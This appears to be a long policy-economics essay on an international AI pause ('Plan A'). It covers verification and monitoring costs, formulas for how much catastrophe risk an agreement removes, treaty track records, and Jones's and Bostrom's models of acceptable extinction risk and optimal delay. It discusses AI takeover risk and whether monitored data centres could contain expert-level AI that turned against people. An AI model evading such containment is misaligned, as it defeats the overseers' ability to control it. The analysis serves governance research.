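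*AI breakout time*, a forum post about enforcing a pause, argues that pausing at a higher capability level leaves less time to stop a cheater, because stronger AI speeds up the research needed to build its successor. Gan's pause begins at the start of the takeoff. From the midpoint of the capability index, a leader at full speed would need only about three months to finish, less than half the critical window.

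### The price of inspection

Gan has no evidence for the values of survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also only illustrative. That cost can be compared very roughly with practical estimates. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each country 57 percent of its gain from cooperation, or about $570 billion if that gain were worth $1 trillion. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, put the initial verification hardware in the single-digit billions, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. If monitoring cost a tenth of Gan's figure, the critical window would shrink from 6.89 months to about three weeks, and the agreement in the main example would no longer fail at month 18.9.

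Besides the cost of the hardware, a pause would require paying inspectors to search for undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but searchers could not rule one out. A 32 percent chance of detecting a site that large within a year seems a modest requirement, but a 90 percent chance of finding smaller sites could be much harder to achieve.

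Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the secrets that inspections expose. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Including the loss of secrecy would increase the burden of monitoring and make the failure date earlier. This loss could also be greater for one country than the other, and the country with more to hide could block the agreement.

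Findings in the game are always true and public. In practice, a false alarm could restart the race, and a country might keep a real finding secret to protect its sources. Repeated dealings could help the agreement hold, since a country that expected further gains from cooperation would have more to lose by cheating. Gan solves each review separately, which leaves out this effect.

The game has only two players, the United States and China. A third country outside the agreement could openly advance towards the level of AI capability at which they had paused, and inspecting the two of them would not slow it down. The pause would then have to end before that country caught up, or the two powers would have to bring it into the agreement and pay to monitor it too.

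## The odds that Plan A is adopted, kept and effective

Gan's model assumes two countries have already agreed to pause, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely they are to sign. The researchers behind Plan A give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the plan happens, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. These judgements give a rough estimate of how much risk the plan removes, but the amount depends heavily on what happens if the agreement collapses.

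### What the two countries would agree to

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander (2026), who helped with the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while other governments follow their own interests and try to cheat when it benefits them.

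The deal starts with the two governments taking joint control of where new advanced AI chips go. Few companies can design or manufacture these chips. Large data centres use too much electricity to hide, and customer records lead to most of the other existing chips. Alexander reports an estimate that 98.5 percent of them would be found. The chips go into licensed data centres that inspectors from the other country can visit. The data centres also have monitoring devices, which engineers would need a year or two to finish developing. The devices would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first, which is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

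After a temporary halt, companies resume development under a ceiling on AI capability, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts. According to Plan A, secure data centres and constant monitoring could contain AI of that level even if it turned against people, but could not contain superintelligence. Vast numbers of expert-level systems then work on alignment. If they have not solved it by 2040, the pause continues.

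Companies would also have to publish their research, including their training methods, but not their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Publication would expose dangerous practices and remove much of the profit from inventing better algorithms, so progress would come mainly from adding chips, which inspectors can count.

Kokotajlo expects that if the deal collapsed, a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centres, either with a kill switch or by attacking the buildings, which would stand in a third country. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

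Change would still be fast under Plan A's slowdown. Plan A projects that the economy will roughly double each year and that only 8 percent of Americans will have paid work by 2036–37. If these projections are right, the loss from delay would be far smaller than under a complete stop.

### Combining the estimates

An agreement has one effect on risk if states keep it and another if they break it. A formula that includes both is

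**Risk removed = A × [C × (P₀ − K) + (1 − C) × (P₀ − B)]**

A is the probability that states adopt the agreement, and C is the probability that they keep it if they adopt it. P₀ is still the probability of catastrophe without the agreement. K is the probability of catastrophe if they keep the agreement, and B is the probability if they adopt it and then break it. If a broken agreement is more dangerous than none, B is higher than P₀ and the last term is negative.

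Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" could mean anything above 50 percent. Suppose it means a 60 percent risk without Plan A, and the average risk after adoption is 15 percent, including the cases where the deal fails. Adoption then lowers the risk by 45 percentage points. If the chance of adoption is 12 percent, near the middle of the authors' range, the plan's expected effect is a reduction of 0.12 × 45, or 5.4 points. The reduction is 2.25 points if the chance of adoption is 5 percent, and 9 points if it is 20 percent.

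The 60% and 15% estimates cover slightly different events. The baseline estimate is the chance of losing control of AI, while the estimate under the plan is the chance of a total catastrophe, which might also come from a world war or a bioweapon. If both estimates covered total catastrophe, the baseline would probably be higher and the plan would look somewhat better.

A bigger difficulty is whether Kokotajlo's 15 percent already allows for collapse. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), someone speaking for the project gave about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or become badly degraded by 2040. If the 15 percent includes that possibility, multiplying by C would count it twice. If it assumes the deal holds, C has to be included. In that case, if half of all such deals collapse and the risk then returns to 60 percent, the expected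 effect falls from 5.4 points to 2.7.

On the more favourable reading, the deal collapses half the time and the average risk is 15 percent. The risk after a collapse is then at most 30 percent, even if a deal that holds removes all danger. Surprisingly, this would make a Plan A that collapsed at most half as dangerous as never having had one. That could be true if most collapses came late, after years of successful safety research. The two estimates may also come from people who disagree with each other.

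| Assumptions | Risk removed if adopted | Expected effect at 12% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls from 60% to an average of 15%, collapses included | 45 points | 5.4 points |
| Half of deals collapse, and risk returns to 60% | 22.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Half collapse, and risk rises to 80% | 12.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Half collapse, but risk is then only 40% | 32.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Baseline is 30%, and the deal lowers it to an average of 7.5% | 22.5 points | 2.7 points |

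The last row might suit someone who thinks there is an even chance that superintelligence will not arrive in this period. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the plan, thinks adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not going to arrive before 2050.

A low baseline risk also makes collapse more worrying. Suppose the risk is 60 percent without a deal, 15 percent if the deal holds and 80 percent if it collapses. The deal then reduces risk if the chance of compliance is above 31 percent. If the baseline is instead 10 percent, a deal that holds lowers it to 2.5 percent, and a collapse raises it by the same 20 points, to 30 percent, the chance of compliance has to be above 73 percent. Someone who thinks the race is moderately dangerous therefore needs a much more reliable agreement than someone who thinks it is probably fatal.

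These figures count only catastrophe risk. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critic argues that pursuing the plan would also destroy other things of value. A full estimate would subtract any such losses.

### How the deal might end

The authors consider open collapse much more likely than successful cheating. The project's commenter gave a covert programme about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. Such a programme would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal, and it could not easily use legal AI systems for its research because monitors would notice.

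Past agreements also tended to end publicly. Alexander points out that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better detection would have done little to save either, because governments openly stopped participating. If the project's estimates are right, extra inspectors would address secret violations, which are the smaller of Plan A's two compliance problems.

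Because the deal might collapse, Plan A does not recommend waiting fifty years. It aims to finish the alignment work while the deal still holds. Gan finds that a pause becomes harder to keep as computing power grows, which is another reason for haste unless the threat to destroy new data centres works as planned.

Destroying those data centres would remove the computing power that both countries had added since signing, but the countries would keep what they had learned. When the AI Futures Project announced the plan, one reader objected that only a few American companies might be able to build superintelligence today, but dozens of laboratories around the world might be able to after years of published research. Having more laboratories in the race would raise B above the baseline. Published safety research would lower B, because laboratories that returned to racing would know more about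 alignment.

Another reader proposed a deal that would do more to limit the damage if it collapsed. The two countries would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines inside those factories. Rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement. The project replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would be a greater risk. A secret stock of 100,000 would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where everyone has advanced AI, but might be enough to win in a world with almost no chips.

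### How much safer a working deal would be

K, the risk if both countries keep the deal, depends on whether they can solve alignment in about a decade. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do it alone in that time. He thinks a billion honest, expert-level AI systems, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, plausibly could within a few years. Mowshowitz agrees with a critic that the case for Plan A holds only if alignment is hard enough to require a long delay but easy enough to solve before the deal ends. The delay would be largely wasted if alignment took six months to solve, and the agreement would probably end first if it took fifty years.

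Some critics expect the deal to fail even if both governments obey it. One thinks millions of expert-level AI systems would produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules. The project replied that AI research on legal chips would be highly regulated and fully visible, and that the pause should come at a lower capability level if expert-level AI proves too hard to contain. A lower pause would be safer, but people would have less capable AI to help with alignment, so they might achieve less during the decade.

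Others worry more about ideas than chips. A much more efficient learning algorithm might let someone build superintelligence on modest hardware that no inspector would notice. One commenter imagined a regulator with 200 staff trying to judge whether a new training method from India was dangerous, while also handling complaints about a European system's bias against minorities and an ocean data centre's harm to fish. He doubted that such agencies could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. Plan A relies partly on reducing the incentive to develop new algorithms, since a company gains little from an idea it has to publish, though the first to use it might still gain something before rivals caught up.

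The 45-point reduction is also statistically flawed, because the 60 percent baseline covers all possible futures while the 15 percent covers only those in which governments adopt the plan. Leaders willing to sign it might well have taken other precautions without it. If the risk in those futures would have been 45 percent without the plan, the plan removes only 30 points, for an expected effect of 3.6 points. The 45 points could also be an underestimate. In the scenario, Washington acts because a series of frightening incidents convinces it that the situation is out of control. If governments would sign only when the risk was unusually high, say 75 percent, the plan would remove 60 points, for an expected effect of 7.2 points.

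Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under an earlier version of Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent a takeover. An agreement accounts for only part of that 68-point difference, because a world that follows Plan A also has far more political will than one that follows Plan E, and some of that will would reduce the risk even without a treaty.

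### What past treaties achieved

The record of other treaties suggests a more cautious estimate. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Trade and finance agreements consistently had their intended effects, but agreements on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. In those fields, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results.

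Their finding is about effectiveness, which can be low even when compliance is perfect. States often promise to do what they would have done anyway, so keeping the promise changes nothing. For example, states could easily comply with a version of Plan A that capped AI at a level nobody could reach before 2040, but it would remove no risk.

Someone who knew only that Plan A was a security agreement should therefore expect it to achieve little. But the plan has the feature that Hoffman and colleagues found promising, since a country that broke it could lose its new data centres. Treaties also vary widely around the average, and the ozone treaty, an environmental agreement, has a strong record of compliance. The 224 studies are not a random sample of treaties, so nobody can infer a failure rate for AI agreements from them. As a rough compromise, a reader might give equal weight to the authors'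 estimate and to the possibility that the plan would have no effect. The reduction would then be 22.5 points if governments adopted the plan, and 2.7 points after accounting for the chance that they don't.

### Will governments sign?

Semafor's commentator thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. China's position is especially uncertain. Alexander argues that China is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. Two critics discussed by Mowshowitz doubt the terms would amount to a tie, because the United States would insist on staying ahead and China would refuse to stay behind. A reader of the project's announcement added that a deal could benefit China but hurt its leaders, since much richer citizens with advanced AI might be harder to control. Another replied that losing the race to the United States would threaten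 those leaders even more.

American politics could also produce a policy other than Plan A. A reader of *AI 2040* argued that if voters came to hate and fear AI companies, a candidate could promise to nationalise them, which is simpler to explain than a treaty with China. Mowshowitz thinks that governments can do things that seem impossible until a crisis arrives, and gives the Covid lockdowns as an example. But even in a crisis, governments might choose a drastic policy other than Plan A.

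Stricter terms tend to make an agreement more effective but less likely to be adopted. In the AI Futures Project example that Gan used to calibrate the race between laboratories, requiring safety cases (developers' documented arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use) lowers the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. The same proportional cut would lower a 60 percent baseline to 32 percent, a reduction of 28 percentage points, compared with 45 for Plan A. The safety-case rule would match Plan A's expected reduction of 5.4 points if it had a 19 percent chance of adoption, and would more than double it at 40 percent.

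A country could introduce such a rule by itself, and doing so might make a treaty easier to reach. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he may regret writing a scenario in which little important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make that deal more likely. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to the extent that they copy American discoveries, though Gan's results suggest the American lead would shrink in the meantime.

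A government deciding whether to sign should leave the odds of adoption out of its calculation. If the other country is also ready to sign, signing lowers the probability of catastrophe by the full 45 percentage points, or by 22.5 if the 15 percent applies only to a deal that holds and half of such deals collapse. Using the 45-point figure, each percentage point that campaigners add to the odds of adoption lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.45 points. A campaign that failed to win this agreement might also build support for another one, and some of the plan's readers hope it will lead to a full shutdown.

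The odds of adoption can change quickly. Lawfare reported that Kokotajlo revised his estimate within about a month of publishing the plan. In that time, employees of the leading AI companies had released their July letter, which he called "really encouraging".

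## Economic growth against extinction risk: the calculations of Charles Jones

The benefits of Plan A are measured as percentage-point reductions in catastrophe risk, while its costs would be slower growth and later cures. To compare them, economists need a common unit. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the value that people place on their own lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; published in an economics journal in 2024) calculates how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth.

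### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose that using an advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but carries a hazard δ of extinction each year. After T years of use, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. If u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets in a year from consuming c, the best T is the one that maximises

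**e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))**

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice. One more year of use destroys u(c) with probability δ, an expected loss of δu(c). It also raises consumption by gc. Each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to wellbeing, so the gain is gcu′(c). Gain and loss balance when

**u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ**

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left. Average consumption in Jones's example is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, and the AI should run until it equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction.

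With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, growth divided by risk is 10, so the AI should run until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so nobody should switch the AI on. The break-even risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones describes the 1 and 2 percent figures as "completely made up".

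How long the AI should run depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling consumption adds as much wellbeing for a rich person as for a poor one. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
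|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

In the first row, the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must increase 55-fold to raise it from 6 to 10. Jones finds it remarkable that such a standard assumption justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction. In the second row, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set at 1. People today are at 6, and infinite consumption would bring them only to 7, so they have much more to lose than to gain.

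Jones points out that poor people should be willing to accept more risk than rich people. With γ at 2, the break-even risk is 4 percent a year for someone who consumes half the average and 0.8 percent for someone who consumes twice the average. Governments of rich and poor countries could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still want different limits on it.

### Why longer lives change the answer

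The simple model leaves out medical progress, and it assumes that without AI there is no growth at all. In a second model, the economy grows at 2 percent a year without AI. Adopting AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, after which survivors enjoy faster growth and perhaps longer lives. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
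|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This gain matters far more than added wealth because extra years of life don't diminish in value the way extra consumption does. For any one person, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss, so a large enough cut in one risk can compensate for an increase in the other.

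A lower discount rate usually strengthens the case for caution, and it does in Jones's model if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In Jones's simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

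Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction also prevents future generations from existing, would accept less risk.

More importantly for an agreement, these cutoffs apply to giving up AI permanently, while a pause gives up only a few years of it. With γ at 2, 10 percent growth and a halved death rate, adopting AI is worthwhile at a 10 percent risk, but waiting a year is better if the delay lowers the risk to 9.5 percent. If AI brought growth without longer lives and carried a 4 percent risk, a year's delay would need to lower that risk by only about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall, and to apply his cutoffs once it cannot.

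As Jones summarises their work, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are partly irreversible. Extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible harm. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe, with a value of 100, or dangerous, with a loss of 60. Adopting it now has an expected value of 20. If waiting a year would reveal which it is but lower the value of a safe technology to 95, waiting has an expected value of half of 95, or 47.5. But if people could adopt it now and withdraw a dangerous version with a loss of only 2, adopting it now would have an expected value of 49 and would be better than waiting.

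### A much stricter answer, and the reason for it

Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)* and find that much less risk is acceptable. They consider an AI that takes over decision-making and either raises growth to 30 percent a year or kills everyone immediately. With a 3 percent discount rate, the largest acceptable risk is 45 percent if γ is 1, 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2, which is thousands of times lower than Jones's cutoff for the same γ.

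Most of the difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and their results correspond to a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence. When γ is 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 years in Jones's model. Even when γ is 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. People who take dangerous jobs for modestly higher pay do not value their lives that highly. The calculation is good evidence that tolerance for risk falls quickly as γ rises, but its cutoffs are too strict to use as estimates.

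Growiec and Prettner also warn that political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may make the decision, could be much less averse to risk than most people. An agreement that gave more people a say might therefore change the decision even if it produced no new knowledge about AI.

### How much safety is worth buying

*The A.I. Dilemma* models a society that can only accept or refuse a risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that advanced AI is coming and calculates how much to spend on making it safer.

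The calculation relies on the value of a statistical life, the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Governments infer such figures from surveys and behaviour, such as how much extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

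Suppose a society spends x on safety and consumes the rest of its income, c. Spending lowers the extinction risk δ, and V is the discounted value of surviving. The last dollar spent should cost as much wellbeing as it is expected to save, which leads to

**x/c = η × δ × V/(c × u′(c))**

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses 0.01 for η, a risk of 1 percent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying these gives 0.018, so the society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP. The value of η is a guess, and the answer is proportional to it.

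Jones then builds a fuller model with a single 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering it to 0.75 percent. The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

The cost side of this result appears to be too low by a factor of ten. Ten years at 15.8 percent adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. Yet Jones calculates that getting rid of all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The model seems to count ten years of spending when it works out how much safety the money buys, but only one year when it works out the cost. If the cost also covers ten years, the same spending is right only for a risk ten times as high:

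| Spending per year | Risk that justifies it in the paper | Risk that justifies it if all ten years of cost count |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% of GDP | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% of GDP | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% of GDP | 2% | 20% |

The 1.8 percent estimate needs a similar correction. It is right if all the spending happens in a single year, but spread over ten years, it comes to about 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or $56 billion for the United States.

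To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, drawing the risk from a range of 0 to 2 percent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is tiny or when spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline, for example, zero spending would be best if the risk were 0.1 percent or if spending were a fifth as effective. With all ten years of cost included, spending nothing is best whenever the risk is below about 2.4 percent.

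The case for large spending therefore depends on the risk being higher than Jones assumed, though the median estimates of 5 or 10 percent in a survey of AI researchers would be high enough. Jones later turned the paper into a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In the chapter's abstract, he still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases. In January 2026, he told Gilson (2026) that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

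Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion by an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They consider a $400 billion package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. If the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over a decade, it saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the result does not depend on caring about future generations.

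The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, but they measure neither. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the result is of little use for judging an agreement that would hold back a whole industry.

### What a pause would cost

A pause would also increase safety, and its main drawback would be lost output. Jones compares it with the response to Covid, when the United States gave up almost 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He does not argue that this was the right amount.

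Few published studies estimate the economic cost of delaying AI. As of September 2026, Guthmann had seen no great analysis of the question (*How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, 2026). The most useful estimate is in Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND. It compares an economy in which AI remains a tool for human workers with one in which AI agents can replace workers and copy themselves. Across 1,000 simulations, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average between 2025 and 2045.

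Sytsma finds that, at a discount rate of 8 percent, bringing the start of self-copying agents forward by a year is worth a median of 0.6 times annual GDP, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.2 to 3.8. These figures assume that the agents are safe and that no rival country exists, so they measure the economic loss from delay but not any gains from it.

The value of a statistical life makes it possible to compare this loss with a change in extinction risk. One percentage point of extinction risk is 3.3 million expected deaths among 330 million Americans. At $10 million per life, avoiding those deaths is worth $33 trillion, slightly more than a year of US GDP. Sytsma's median estimate of the loss is about $19 trillion, so a year's delay would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. At the 95th percentile of the loss, the delay would have to lower the risk by 3.6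 points.

The loss from a delay depends on whether it postpones the AI boom or shortens it. Suppose AI would raise US growth from 2 to 10 percent for ten years, after which growth would return to 2 percent. If the boom starts and ends a year late, output is about 7 percent lower in each of those ten years and then catches up. Discounted at 3 percent, the loss is about $33 trillion, which a cut of one percentage point in extinction risk would offset. If the boom starts a year late but ends on the original date, output stays 7 percent lower forever. The loss is then about $480 trillion, and the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 14 points. Both figures treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, however rich they are. After ten years of 10 percent growth, people would be 2.6 times as rich, and with γ at 2 an extra dollar would be worth only about a seventh as much to them.

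The largest published figure also depends on whether the economy catches up after a pause. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) is a private investor's model of a two-year international pause beginning in 2028. It estimates $112 trillion in lost AI revenue and an immediate 27.8 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index. The model assumes that growth without a pause would reach 30 percent a year by 2040, and that regulation halves the rate of AI progress after the pause ends. Shortening the pause from two years to one barely changes the fall in share prices, so most of the loss is not due to the pause itself. A reader commented that money leaving AI would move to the next-best industry rather than disappear.

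Jones's model with longer lives, Sytsma's median and the example with a full catch-up together suggest that a year's delay must lower extinction risk by about half a percentage point to one point to be worthwhile. If the baseline risk is 10 percent, as assumed earlier, a first year of delay that removes a fifth of it (2 points) is clearly worthwhile, but one that removes a twentieth (half a point) might not be.

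### From one decision-maker to several states

Jones's calculations assume a single decision-maker who can stop AI everywhere. They give the value of avoiding a risk, but how much of that risk a particular agreement would avoid has to be estimated separately. Suppose a year's delay costs the United States $19 trillion. If every leading country joins, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, which is worth $66 trillion to Americans, well above the cost of the delay. If the United States delays alone and its rivals continue, the risk might fall by only 0.4 points, worth $13 trillion, which is less than the delay costs.

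By this rough measure, Plan A's ten-year delay would have to reduce risk by 5 to 10 percentage points to be justified. The estimates in the previous section ranged from 12.5 to 45 points if governments adopted the plan. The required reduction is probably overstated, because AI would continue to improve and raise growth for much of the decade. The comparison also depends on a baseline risk of 30 to 60 percent. If someone put the baseline at 5 percent and required a one-point reduction for each year of delay, they could not justify ten years even if the agreement removed all the risk.

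Jones told Gilson that competition among AI laboratories is a classic prisoner's dilemma, and he suggested that international agreements might control advanced AI as they have controlled nuclear weapons. His model contains no such agreement, but putting a value on a life also helps show why states might share the cost of one. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their most cautious assumptions, the measure is worth $646 billion to the United States, less than its cost, so the United States should not pay for it alone. It would still be worth funding if other countries, whose citizens would also be safer, paid part of the cost.

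## The best date for superintelligence, with and without future generations

Jones's models show how much danger a society might accept in exchange for wealth and longer lives, but not how long it should wait if the danger shrinks with time while people keep dying of ordinary causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who also helped write the 2013 race model, calculates the best delay under dozens of assumptions. He counts only people alive now, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. If future generations count as well, the same reasoning often leads to a delay of decades. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore want agreements of very different lengths.

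### How much risk a longer life would justify

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die too. He assumes the average person has 40 years left. A safe superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, which gives an average of 1,400 more years of life. An unsafe one would kill everyone at once.

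Suppose people must either launch superintelligence now, with a probability x of catastrophe, or never launch it. Launching raises their life expectancy if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

so x can be as high as 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how well the treatments work. If they add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 percent. If they double the 40 years to 80, it is 50 percent, as in Jones's simpler example.

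In this formula, x is the chance of extinction. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of building such an AI. Some of his readers worried that it might instead keep people alive in permanent servitude. If one catastrophe in ten led to 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a good outcome would be good, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe would drop from 97 to 88 percent.

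Another reader applied the 97 percent threshold to a different bargain, in which 97 percent of people are killed now so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Under the model, this bargain and Bostrom's gamble are equally good, since both give people an average of 42 more years. Most people would find the bargain monstrous. But its survivors could have descendants, while extinction would leave none, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse.

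Bostrom replied that the threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if expected deaths are equal. This fairly defends the 97 percent figure, which his later models replace with much lower ones. But those models, like Jones's, treat a 19 percent risk of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 19 percent of the population, or more than 1.5 billion people.

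### When waiting stops being worthwhile

People can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens now, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent). A year's delay lowers p, which improves everyone's chance of a very long life. But a share m₀ of the population dies during that year, and a fraction 1 − p of those people would have survived the launch. Those who wait also get to live through the year itself, which is worth 1/1,400 of a very long life. Delay therefore pays as long as

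**yearly fall in p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁**

People should wait as long as the risk falls each year by more than the share of them who would die waiting but would have survived with a launch. At a 20 percent risk, this means a fall of more than about 1.9 percentage points a year (2.5 × 0.8 − 0.07). At a 50 percent risk, the threshold is 1.2 points, because a launch would have saved fewer of the people who die.

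If safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, the two sides become equal when the risk reaches

**p\* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

where r is the continuous rate of safety progress. When research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6 percent. People should then launch at once if the risk is already lower, and otherwise wait until it falls to that level. Bostrom's results include these:

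| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

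Long delays are best when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. People have little reason to wait if safety progress is very slow, and they soon no longer need to if it is very fast.

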